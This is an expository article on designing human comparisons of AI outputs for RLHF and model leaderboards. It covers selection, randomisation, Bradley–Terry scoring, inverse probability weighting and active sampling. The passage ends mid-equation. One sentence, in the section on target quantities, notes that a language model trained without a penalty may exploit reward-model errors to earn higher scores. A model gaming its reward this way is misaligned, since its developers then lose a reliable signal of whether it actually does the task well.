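# Collecting human feedback on AI outputs so that causal conclusions hold

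## What human comparisons are used for, and what can make them mislead

Human feedback on AI outputs consists of people's judgments of text, code or images produced by an AI system. The most common form is the comparison, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and says which is better. Developers train large language models on such judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and evaluators use them to rank models. Comparisons are popular partly because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The prompts and responses that a rater sees may be chosen at random, by an algorithm designed to find informative cases, or by the rater. If raters see different outputs, their judgments can lead an analyst to different conclusions even when their tastes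 are exactly the same.

### From prompt to label

The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where anyone can compare chatbots. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt without opening an account, and answers from two unnamed models appear side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation and then votes, after which the site reveals the models. Paid annotation has the same stages, with different people in charge of each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA with more than 40,000 comparisons by paid annotators.

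Visitors to compar:IA write most of the prompts themselves, and fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggestions. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of prompts, perhaps because schools use the site heavily, so an average over its votes gives those subjects a lot of weight. Wang and colleagues instead took prompts from two archives of other people's chats and balanced the selection by language, or by topic and complexity. Their judges therefore lacked the prompt writer's knowledge of what the prompt was meant to get. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that can search the web, has users judge answers to their own prompts, arguing that only the original user knows the intent behind a prompt. When three experts judged 100 of its comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time with ties left out, where guessing would have given 50%.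 But Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists as an open question whether people should judge answers to their own prompts at all, since they may reward a model for flattering them.

The next choice is which models write the responses. Wang and colleagues used two different models from a pool of 17 for each prompt. A developer improving a particular model will usually want responses from that model or its close relatives, which Lambert calls on-policy data. In either case, people can vote only for responses that the models produce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model almost never produces the religious reply, researchers cannot learn from the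 votes who wanted it. Zhang and colleagues ran 21 models on everyday prompts and found that in 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses included none that leaned towards traditional values or towards "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

Sites differ in how they pick the two models to compare from the pool. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA that had a clear winner. The models were picked at random in 72% of these votes and by the visitor in 19%, and most of the rest came from a mode that pairs a large model with a small one. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known site of this kind, the platform picks the models and changes its sampling weights as models come and go, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Arena states in its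 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that publicly available models typically have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments such as extra exposure for new and leading models.

Order matters as well, because a rater may favour whichever answer is on the left. It seems to have had little effect in these two datasets. The answer in the "A" position won 49.94% of the compar:IA votes, and the average score in HelpSteer3-Preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues add that even a real imbalance would be ambiguous, since it could come from raters' habits or from stronger models appearing more often on one side.

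Public sites that let anyone rate are still making a choice about who rates. Wang and colleagues worked with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for code. Annotators from one contractor gave mostly firm verdicts, while verdicts from another contractor's annotators clustered around a tie. The contractors may have trained people differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts. The data can't separate these explanations because the contractor and the prompts changed together. Screening raters can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

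Finally, people may not give a label at all. By February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and about 250,000 votes on conversations. This gap somewhat overstates how often people didn't vote, since one conversation can contain several prompts. Response rates are far lower for feedback buttons inside a working tool. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. Analysts then discard some of the labels they do get. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties. Wang and colleagues dropped every sample that any annotator had called invalid on both sides, and every sample on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely.

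### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model's loss

Most analysts turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assumes that each item has one score s, and that item i beats item j with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only differences between scores matter. In a ranking of language models, each item is a language model. A reward model applies the same formula to single responses, using a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Training minimises the loss −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w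 is the response the rater chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

Fang and colleagues point out that analysts who fit such scores assume, usually without saying so, that the pairs were chosen without regard to how strong the items were. A site that gives leading models extra exposure violates this assumption. Whether the violation causes a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know.

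### Three uses and their target quantities

One vote often serves several purposes. Arena's *How It Works* explains that users' votes shape the public leaderboard and that the company passes some of their feedback to model developers. Termignon and colleagues likewise offer the compar:IA data for training and evaluation. Each purpose has its own target quantity, the number the data are meant to estimate.

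A reward model should estimate the probability that people would prefer one response to another on prompts and responses that are not in the data. The most important responses are those the language model will write during training. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model may start writing responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, and exploit those errors to earn higher scores.

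Ranking models doesn't require knowing why people voted as they did. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the target of a ranking as the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best over a fixed population of prompts, with every pair of models counting equally. A simpler target in the same framework, the win rate of one model against another, doesn't require that knowledge either.

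The effect of a feature, such as length, is another kind of quantity. It is how much more likely approval would become if the response were longer but its content stayed the same.

The compar:IA votes can be used to rank models, but they can't show how much a feature such as length or bold type affects voters' choices. Zilinskas and colleagues used the votes to rate 116 models. But longer answers also tend to contain more bold type and more lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others the analysis includes. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold type went with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, and with 11.0% higher odds once it also included length and vocabulary. Most of these votes compared randomly assigned models, but length and formatting were never randomized, so they varied along with everything else about the answer. Voters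 may like bold type for itself, or better models may happen to lay out better answers more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could distinguish these explanations. Such an experiment might take a single model's answers and show each visitor a long or a short version at random, which would measure the effect of length but would not rank models.

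Human comparisons can also fail as training data for a reward model. PRISM is a preference dataset with responses from 21 language models. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn a preference for traditional values from it because the responses varied too little. A ranking of the 21 models could still be sound, since it only has to cover what those models write.

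### The shown pair as a treatment

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the statistical vocabulary of potential outcomes, which describes what would have happened otherwise, to preference data. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the doctor observes only one of them. In a comparison, the treatment is the pair that the rater sees, and the outcome is the label. The 104 models that compar:IA offered in February 2026 form 5,356 possible pairs for any prompt. A visitor has a potential vote for each pair, and the site records only one.

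Researchers disagree about whether the prompt is part of the treatment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say it is, while Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, regard it as context and define the treatment as only the pair of responses. The second definition suits a ranking over whatever prompts visitors bring. A reward model needs the first because it has to predict what people would say about prompts they would never have written.

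If three conditions hold, the average label that analysts observe for a pair equals the average they would have obtained by showing that pair to everyone:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one the rater would give to the recorded pair. On compar:IA 11.2% of conversations went on after the vote, so an analyst who measured the whole conversation would attach the vote to text the voter had not yet seen.
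- Unconfoundedness: what a rater sees does not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the judgment. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon and like them, so votes on self-written prompts can exaggerate the general public's taste for jargon.
- Overlap: every pair, or every combination of features, that one wants to learn about has a real chance of appearing. Complete answers are usually long, so raters seldom meet one that is both complete and succinct, and their votes say little about which of the two qualities they value.

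Choosing pairs of responses at random ensures unconfoundedness for the pair, and a language model's random sampling of its responses can act as a form of random assignment. Randomising pairs does not remove any confounding from prompts that raters write themselves. Overlap can also fail in a perfectly randomised study, because randomisation does not create responses that no model produces.

Weak overlap is also easy to miss, because a developer who tests only on held-out data from the same source may see almost no drop in accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for how well it follows instructions. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on sets of comparisons in which the two qualities were more or less strongly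 correlated. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new comparisons of the same kind, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on comparisons where the correlation ran the other way. Every combination of the two qualities remained possible, so unlimited data would have solved the problem in principle, but the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, well within the range where accuracy fell.

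### Weighting by selection probability

Unequal exposure is easier to correct than missing exposure if the selection probabilities are known. A selection probability is the probability, given what was known at the time, that a rater would see a particular pair. Inverse probability weighting weights each judgment by one divided by its pair's selection probability, so a vote on a pair with a selection probability of 0.1 counts ten times.

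If model A beats model B in 80% of comparisons and model C in 40%, its average win rate is 60% when both opponents count equally. If the platform instead shows A against B nine times out of ten and against C the rest of the time, A's overall win rate is 76%.

| Pair | Selection probability | Votes | Wins for A | Weight per vote | Weighted votes | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 900 | 720 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 800 |
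| A against C | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 760 | | 2,000 | 1,200 |

A wins 76% of the raw votes. After weighting, A wins 1,200 out of 2,000, which is the correct 60%. The weighted estimate is less precise than one from an even split, because 100 votes now carry half of the total weight. Its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the platform had split the same 1,000 votes evenly.

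Sargent and colleagues apply the same weights in adaptive sampling, where earlier votes influence which pair comes next. Each weight then uses the pair's probability at the time it was selected. Arena also reweights, and states that its scores therefore remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. Reweighting cannot correct for the absence of a pair whose probability was zero. The weight also cannot be calculated when the probability is unknown, as with the 19% of compar:IA votes in which visitors chose the models themselves.

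### Five positions on choosing what raters see

Researchers and developers disagree about how to choose which outputs people compare. Some would choose at random, so that no unrecorded factor can influence both what people saw and how they judged. Advocates of active sampling would pick the comparisons they expect to be most informative, to get the most precise estimates from a fixed number of judgments. Others would use earlier judgments to choose later comparisons, while giving every pair some chance of selection, and reweight the results by the recorded probabilities. Many who train models want judgments on the current model's own outputs, because the reward model has to be right about those. Some would take the data as they come and correct for selection afterwards, using statistical methods and explicit assumptions about how the data arose.

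## The case for randomising what raters see

When researchers randomly assign people to take a drug or not, the two groups do not differ systematically, so a later difference in their health is evidence about the drug. Researchers who favour choosing outputs at random make the same argument about raters. If each rater sees a randomly chosen prompt and pair of responses, the raters who see one pair will, on average, resemble those who see any other. This holds even if the developer doesn't know what the raters wanted or how they reached their verdicts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard for preference data, and work out what it guarantees.

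### From votes to causal claims

Let L(x; y, y′) be the label a person would give on seeing prompt x with responses y and y′, with 1 for y and 0 for y′. Given consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap, the three conditions from the previous section, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that its average over everybody satisfies

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The right-hand side is the share of raters shown the pair who chose y. In the proof, unconfoundedness implies that the raters who saw the pair would, on average, label it the same way as those who didn't, and overlap ensures that some raters saw it. Consistency then implies that the labels recorded from these raters are the ones they would give if shown the pair.

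Neither step uses scores, so the equation would hold even if raters had circular preferences or voted on length alone. The developer needs the Bradley–Terry model only to convert the share p into a difference in reward, which under that model is log(p/(1 − p)). A developer who distrusts the model can use the win rate without converting it.

Unconfoundedness can also hold without random assignment. If the developer had recorded everything about the raters that influenced both their prompts and their votes, it would be enough to compare raters who were alike in those respects, for example by averaging separately over experts and lay people. But a chatbot company rarely knows what a user was trying to achieve. Random assignment keeps unrecorded goals from biasing the average, though it doesn't reveal them. If half the population loves a formal reply and the other half hates it, a randomised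 study will correctly yield a win rate near 50%, and the developer will learn about the split only by recording something that distinguishes the two groups.

### Why texts need features

Overlap is much harder to achieve with text than with drugs. Every combination of a prompt and two responses is a separate treatment, and most combinations in a dataset have a single rater. A reward model must also score responses that did not exist when the raters voted, and randomising which existing responses raters see cannot achieve overlap for those.

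Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move from whole texts to latent features, such as topic, tone, correctness and length. They assume that some function turns a prompt and a response into a list of features, Z, and that the reward depends on the text only through Z, which they call latent sufficiency. Part of the list, Z^X, describes the prompt alone, and the rest, Z^T, describes the response in light of the prompt. They think prompt features rarely add the same amount to both rewards in a comparison, so these features rarely cancel out. For instance, a good summary is more concise than a good story, so the value of concision depends on the task.

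With sufficiency in place, overlap only has to hold for features. Every combination of prompt features and two sets of response features needs some chance of appearing, and the result becomes

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z′^T = z′^T].

A developer can now predict the vote on a new pair of answers from votes on earlier pairs with the same features. For example, if only tone and correctness affected votes, past votes between formal correct answers and casual wrong ones would predict the vote on another such pair, whatever the wording.

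Unlike the first result, this one requires an assumption about what raters respond to. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which researchers show people randomly chosen biographies of a political candidate to learn whether military service makes the candidate more popular. Two biographies may both mention service while one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Strict sufficiency then fails, because a feature list that records only service omits something that influences readers. A weaker form is enough for estimating an average effect. It allows omitted features to influence readers, provided they are unrelated to the listed ones. Randomly assigning finished texts can't guarantee even this, because the writers have already decided which features go together.

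Analysts who discover the features by looking at the results face a second problem. Their list of features depends on which texts happened to reach which people, and they may mistake a chance pattern for an effect. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends splitting the data at random, in half by default, then finding the features in one part and estimating their effects once in the other. A standard reward model learns its features and their values from the same comparisons, so its internal features do not support causal claims of this kind without a fresh sample.

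### What a lottery can decide

"Randomised" can describe very different studies of human feedback, depending on what the lottery decides.

| What the lottery decides | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which rater gets which prompt | Raters' goals shaping the prompts they judge | Raters may not know what the prompt's writer wanted |
| Which models answer | Some models getting harder prompts | Nobody learns which qualities won the votes |
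| Which responses a model writes | Someone choosing responses to suit the rater | Some responses never appear |
| Which features a response has | Length, tone and accuracy rising and falling together | Changing one feature may change others |
| Which response is on the left | One response always gaining from its position | Position still adds noise |

Randomising one part of the process does not make up for failing to randomise another. The French site compar:IA picks most of its model pairs at random but lets visitors write the prompts. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference gave annotators other people's prompts but reserved science questions for people with relevant degrees. That is sensible if the aim is accurate judgment, but the votes on science then reflect only the preferences of people with those degrees.

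Randomising the models matters most where software would otherwise choose them. Frauen and colleagues discuss routers, programs that send each query to one of several models and often send hard queries to large ones. Suppose a large model satisfies users on 70% of easy queries and 50% of hard ones, and a small model on 60% and 40%. If 80% of the large model's queries are hard and 80% of the small model's are easy, the logged satisfaction rates will be 54% for the large model and 56% for the small one, so the large model will look worse even though it does better on both kinds of query. Routing even a small share of queries at random would expose the mistake.

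The order of responses on the screen is the easiest thing to randomise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that if raters favour the left, one score per response no longer describes the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, suppose the left position adds b to a response's score and the better response has a true lead of d. Random ordering then gives the better response an average win rate of ½σ(d + b) + ½σ(d − b). Equal responses each win exactly 50% of the time. With a lead of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the better response wins 72.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% without the position effect. Random ordering therefore stops position from favouring either response, but it biases the win rate slightly towards 50%.

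Features are the hardest to randomise, because a developer who wants to know whether raters like length for its own sake needs responses that differ only in length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a measure from survey research, the average marginal component effect. It is the probability that a rater prefers a response with a given feature to one without it when their other features are the same, averaged over those other features. The analyst has to decide how to weight the average, for example by giving every combination of features equal weight or by following the mix in the data. If bold type helps only in long answers, its effect could be large under one weighting and small under the other.

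Language models can write the required variants, but they rarely change just one thing. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a model has learnt which words and ideas go together, so an instruction to alter one concept may shift others too. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues tried to make more precise changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They turned single features up or down while the model wrote, but they warn that the resulting texts are still not true counterfactuals, because changing one feature disturbs related ones.

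Feldman and colleagues show why the natural remedy, measuring everything else about the texts and adjusting for it, can backfire. Analysts usually summarise a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its content and style. A rich embedding also encodes whether the text has the feature under study, so there is no overlap, meaning that no treated text has an untreated counterpart with the same embedding. A crude embedding avoids that problem but misses some of the unwanted changes. They instead remove from the embedding whatever predicts the strength of the steered feature and adjust for the rest. In simulations with partly artificial data, this method estimated effects much more accurately than adjusting for the full embedding.

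### Language models already draw lots

The responses themselves need no separate lottery as long as the developer samples them. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and two responses as a treatment with the probability

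π(x, y, y′) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(y′ | x),

where the two responses may come from different models. Anyone with access to the models can compute the last two factors, so the selection probabilities that a survey researcher has to plan in advance come with the data.

Filtering responses before raters see them can make a response's chance of appearing hard to calculate, or reduce it to zero. Suppose a developer draws eight responses and shows raters the two that an existing reward model scores highest. Each response's chance of appearing now depends on the other seven, and the developer would have to estimate it by simulation. If an employee deletes answers that look poor, nobody can reconstruct the probability. Common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens are also filters, and they give many possible responses a probability of zero.

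However, filtering does not always cause confounding. If a filter uses only the text of the responses, it doesn't depend on who the rater is, so the votes on a surviving pair still reflect how people in general would judge it. Such a filter does reduce overlap and make any weights based on the original probabilities inaccurate. Filtering is worse when it depends on the rater, as when a user regenerates an answer until it looks right and only then votes, because the user has then chosen the treatment.

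### Two simulations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens to reward models when the conditions fail. Their first experiment is the UltraFeedback simulation from the previous section. A stronger correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data mainly hurt accuracy on the shifted test, where one response in every comparison was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

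A reward model also needs such conflicts in its training data. When one response is better on both qualities, it wins however the rater weighs them, so the vote gives no information about the weights. If the differences between responses follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons with a conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Each training set had 15,000 comparisons, so at the highest correlation only about 2,000 would have given information about how to weigh truthfulness against obedience.

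This supports randomising features much more than randomising pairs. Drawing pairs at random from UltraFeedback would reproduce the correlation already in it. To break the correlation, a developer must write new responses or deliberately pick the pairs with conflicts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar picked such pairs when they built their training sets.

The second experiment concerns prompts. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts that try to elicit bad behaviour, so the type of prompt always matched the rater's objective. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for helpfulness on the provocative prompts and harmlessness on the ordinary ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, in which the share of prompts that matched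 the rater's objective ranged from 50%, as under random assignment, to 100%.

They trained three kinds of reward model on each set. The simplest received the objective as an extra input. The second had a shared network with a separate output for each objective. The third added adversarial training, which penalises the shared network if its internal representation lets another network predict the objective. Accuracy on crossed cases was as follows.

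| Prompts matching the rater's objective | Objective as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With complete matching, all three models did little better than guessing and the most sophisticated one did worst, so no architecture made up for the missing crossed cases. But with adversarial training, raising the share of crossed cases from zero to 10% recovered more than half of the accuracy that full randomisation recovered. This suggests that a developer could keep most self-written prompts and randomise a modest share.

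A developer might still conclude from ordinary tests that randomising is harmful. On cases where prompt and objective matched, the simplest model scored 64.1% after training on matched data alone and 60.9% after training on the fully randomised set. The randomised set had fewer matched cases because crossed cases replaced some of them, and only a test that included crossed cases would show the benefit.

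Both experiments are partly artificial. In the first, a formula produced the votes. In the second, the crossed labels were synthetic, and the models were given each rater's objective, which developers seldom know. The experiments show convincingly how reward models fail when overlap is weak, but they do not measure how strongly prompts and raters' objectives are linked in real use.

### Crowdsourced ratings as an experiment

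Some developers may already have randomised data without realising it. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) points out that crowdsourcing projects usually assign texts to annotators at random. Forum upvotes lack this randomisation, since people who enjoy hateful posts both read more of them and rate them more highly. Lin and colleagues study ratings of single texts rather than comparisons, and ask how to train a language model to write texts that cause good ratings.

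The target quantity is V(f), the average rating people would give to texts written by model f. The available ratings are of other texts, which the researchers drew with probabilities P_R. If each annotator reads one text chosen evenly from a collection of n, then P_R is 1/n for every text. Lin and colleagues estimate the target by

V̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [P_f(X_i) / P_R(X_i)] · Y_i,

where X_i is a text, Y_i its rating and P_f the probability that model f would write it. This is inverse probability weighting with a numerator, because the ratings must stand in for texts from f and not for an even mixture. Their method, causal preference optimisation, adjusts f to make the estimate as high as possible.

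The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right, but it can be very unstable. Suppose f gives each token of a 100-token text a probability 5% higher than the distribution that produced the text. The ratio is then 1.05^100, or about 131, so one annotator's rating counts as much as 131 ratings with a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also uses a model ĝ trained to predict ratings. It averages the predictions over many generated texts, then adds the weighted average of the errors, Y_i − ĝ(X_i), on the randomised data. The result is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct, a property called double robustness. In a randomised study the researchers know the probabilities, so they can train ĝ on confounded data without biasing the result.

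Lin and colleagues tried both versions on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. One dataset held comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators marked as hateful or not. The other came from an experiment on support for the Hong Kong protests. Its designers built each text from two or three themes chosen at random from a list of seven, such as bravery or mistreatment, and also randomised which readers saw each text. For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained one model on predicted ratings alone, which is close to ordinary RLHF, and another only to imitate the texts.

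GPT-4 then judged pairs of outputs for 2,000 prompts per dataset. On hate speech, the doubly robust version beat both comparison models. On the Hong Kong texts, the plain weighted version beat both, and training on predicted ratings did worse than imitation. The Hong Kong ratings were noisy and hard to predict, so a prediction model probably added more error than it removed. Lin and colleagues also reversed the sign of every rating used to train the prediction model. Ordinary training on predictions then did significantly worse, but the doubly robust version improved. They do not explain the improvement.

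The case for randomised data is strongest in that last test, where the corruption was severe and the randomised ratings corrected it. The other gains are less certain. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which text was better (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4 agreed with them about as weakly. The experiments also depart from the theory. Overlap requires that f only write texts that the annotators had some chance of seeing, but a language model can write endless texts outside any collection. Lin and colleagues also replaced the known probabilities with estimates from a language model fine-tuned on the texts, because this worked better in practice. The guarantee that comes from knowing the probabilities does not automatically extend to estimates.

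### Would a Bayesian randomise?

Statistical decision theory provides a respectable argument against randomising. A Bayesian experimenter has a prior, a set of probabilities for how the world might be, and can use it to calculate the expected error of any assignment of treatments before running the study. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, observes that the expected error of a random design is a weighted average of the expected errors of the assignments it might produce. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so some fixed assignment does at least as well as any random design. If a single assignment is best, any design that could produce a different one does strictly worse.

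Kasy illustrates this with four subjects whose values on one measured characteristic, x, are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In a feedback study, they could be four raters who differ in generosity, each of whom marks either a long or a short version of an answer. The long version adds one point to the mark, and each mark also contains random noise. The analyst estimates the effect of length by subtracting the average mark for the short version from the average for the long one. Kasy computes the mean squared error of this estimate in two possible worlds, one where the characteristic adds x to the mark and one where it subtracts x².

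| How the experimenter assigns the versions | Error if x adds x | Error if x subtracts x² |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip per person, repeated if all get the same version | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Two people per version, at random | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| A coin flip within each pair of neighbours (0 and 1, 2 and 3) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| One version for the middle two, the other for the outer two | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each restriction on the randomisation reduces the error. In the last row, the only remaining choice is between two mirror-image assignments, and Kasy accepts using a coin toss to decide between them. Where subjects differ on many finely measured characteristics, as prompts and raters do, there will generally be only one best assignment and its mirror image.

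Kasy also denies that causal conclusions require random assignment. If the experimenter assigns treatments by a rule that uses only recorded characteristics, then nothing unrecorded can influence both the assignment and the outcome once the analyst accounts for those characteristics. In Kasy's terms, unconfoundedness requires a controlled trial, but not a randomised one. This is a serious objection to the simplest case for randomising, because an algorithm that picks pairs by a documented rule, using the text of the prompt and responses, is no more confounded than random selection.

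The fixed rule can't protect the experimenter from a bad prior. In the table's last row, the error of 5.0 consists of 1 point of noise and 4 points of bias. The bias arises because a curved relationship makes the outer two people differ from the middle two, even though both pairs have the same average characteristic. Kasy's answer is to use a prior broad enough to include such curves, but the experimenter still has to believe that prior.

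Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, build their reply on this weakness. They accept that a pure Bayesian has no reason to randomise. Their experimenter also has to satisfy an audience whose members hold different priors, such as a regulator or journal referees, or else has doubts of their own. This person maximises

λ · (expected result under their own prior) + (1 − λ) · (expected result under the audience's worst prior),

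where λ is the weight on the experimenter's own beliefs. The result is the success rate in the whole population after the experimenter uses the data to choose between two policies.

For any fixed assignment, a sceptic may believe that the untested cases are the ones that would have changed the decision, and more data collected in the same way won't persuade them. If N people are assigned at random, half to each policy, the expected success rate falls short of the best achievable by at most √(1/N), whatever the sceptic believes. With 10,000 people, that is one percentage point. The loss from a fixed assignment is greater than (1 − λ)ξ, where 1 − λ is the weight the experimenter gives to the sceptical audience and ξ measures how badly the sceptic thinks the untested cases could mislead. Randomising is therefore certain to be better once N exceeds 1/((1 − λ)ξ)². In an example from Banerjee and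 colleagues, ξ is 1/8, so the threshold is 256 people if the audience gets half the weight and 6,400 if it gets a tenth.

Kasy and Banerjee and colleagues agree on the mathematics, and both consider worst cases, but at different times. Kasy evaluates them after the assignment has been drawn, when randomness no longer helps. Banerjee and colleagues have a sceptic commit to a prior before the draw. Their approach suits a team that must agree on a procedure in advance, while Kasy's suits critics who examine the finished study. Banerjee and colleagues concede that someone who inspects the realised assignment may well find fault with it.

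In practice their recommendations are close. Kasy suggests that experimenters who want some randomness choose at random among assignments with low expected error. Banerjee and colleagues favour drawing several random assignments and keeping the most balanced, with no more draws than there are subjects and never more than 100. With 100 draws, the chosen assignment has a better than 99% chance of being among the most balanced 5%. Protection against sceptics weakens very slowly as the number of draws grows, and the loss becomes serious only if the experimenter keeps drawing until almost no possible assignment is balanced enough to qualify.

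Banerjee and colleagues expect experimenters to use fixed designs when they have little data and few people to convince, as in early medical research or a firm's test of new machinery. A public ranking of language models has hundreds of thousands of votes and an audience that includes the losing companies, so by their reasoning it should randomise. A developer who has only forty expert judgments and needs to convince only its own engineers may do better to assign each judgment by hand.

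## The case for choosing the most informative comparisons

A developer can learn far more from one comparison than from another that costs the same to label. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates this with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Advocates of active sampling conclude that developers who draw pairs at random waste part of their budget. Decades before language models existed, statisticians developed a theory called optimal design for estimating beforehand how much information each comparison would add. It applies the Bayesian advice to look for the best assignment instead of choosing one at random.

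### The information in one comparison

Most of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a list of d numbers describing the response and θ holds their weights. In a neural reward model, φ is usually the output of the last layer before the score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability p = σ(θᵀz), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between the two responses' features.

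An analyst estimates θ by finding the weights that make the recorded votes most probable. The more sharply this probability falls on either side of its peak, the more precise the estimate. Statisticians call the sharpness Fisher information, and for one vote it is

p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

a matrix with d rows and d columns. It doesn't depend on which response the rater picks, so a developer who knew p could calculate it before asking anyone. The sum over all comparisons is the information matrix M. In large samples, the diagonal of its inverse, M⁻¹, gives the variances of the estimated weights.

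The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely to win and 0.09 when one of them wins 90% of the time. If the feature differences are the same, a developer needs about 2.8 of the lopsided comparisons to learn as much as it would from one even comparison.

Evenly matched pairs are not always the most informative, because z matters too. Two nearly identical responses also split the vote evenly, but votes on them provide almost no information about any weight. The table shows the combined effect of the vote split and z in the simplest case, where responses differ only in length and each unit of length adds 1 to the reward.

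| Difference in length | Longer response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

With a single feature, the most informative comparison is one in which raters choose the better response 92% of the time. With several features, a developer can pair responses that differ greatly but are about equally likely to be chosen, such as a very truthful response and one that follows the instructions much better. These pairs show how raters weigh one quality against the other but little about how strongly they care about the two together, so a good dataset also needs pairs in which one response is better on both.

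Correlated features make it harder to separate weights. Suppose that the differences in two features vary equally and have a correlation of r. If p(1 − p) is roughly constant, the information matrix is proportional to

[1 r; r 1],

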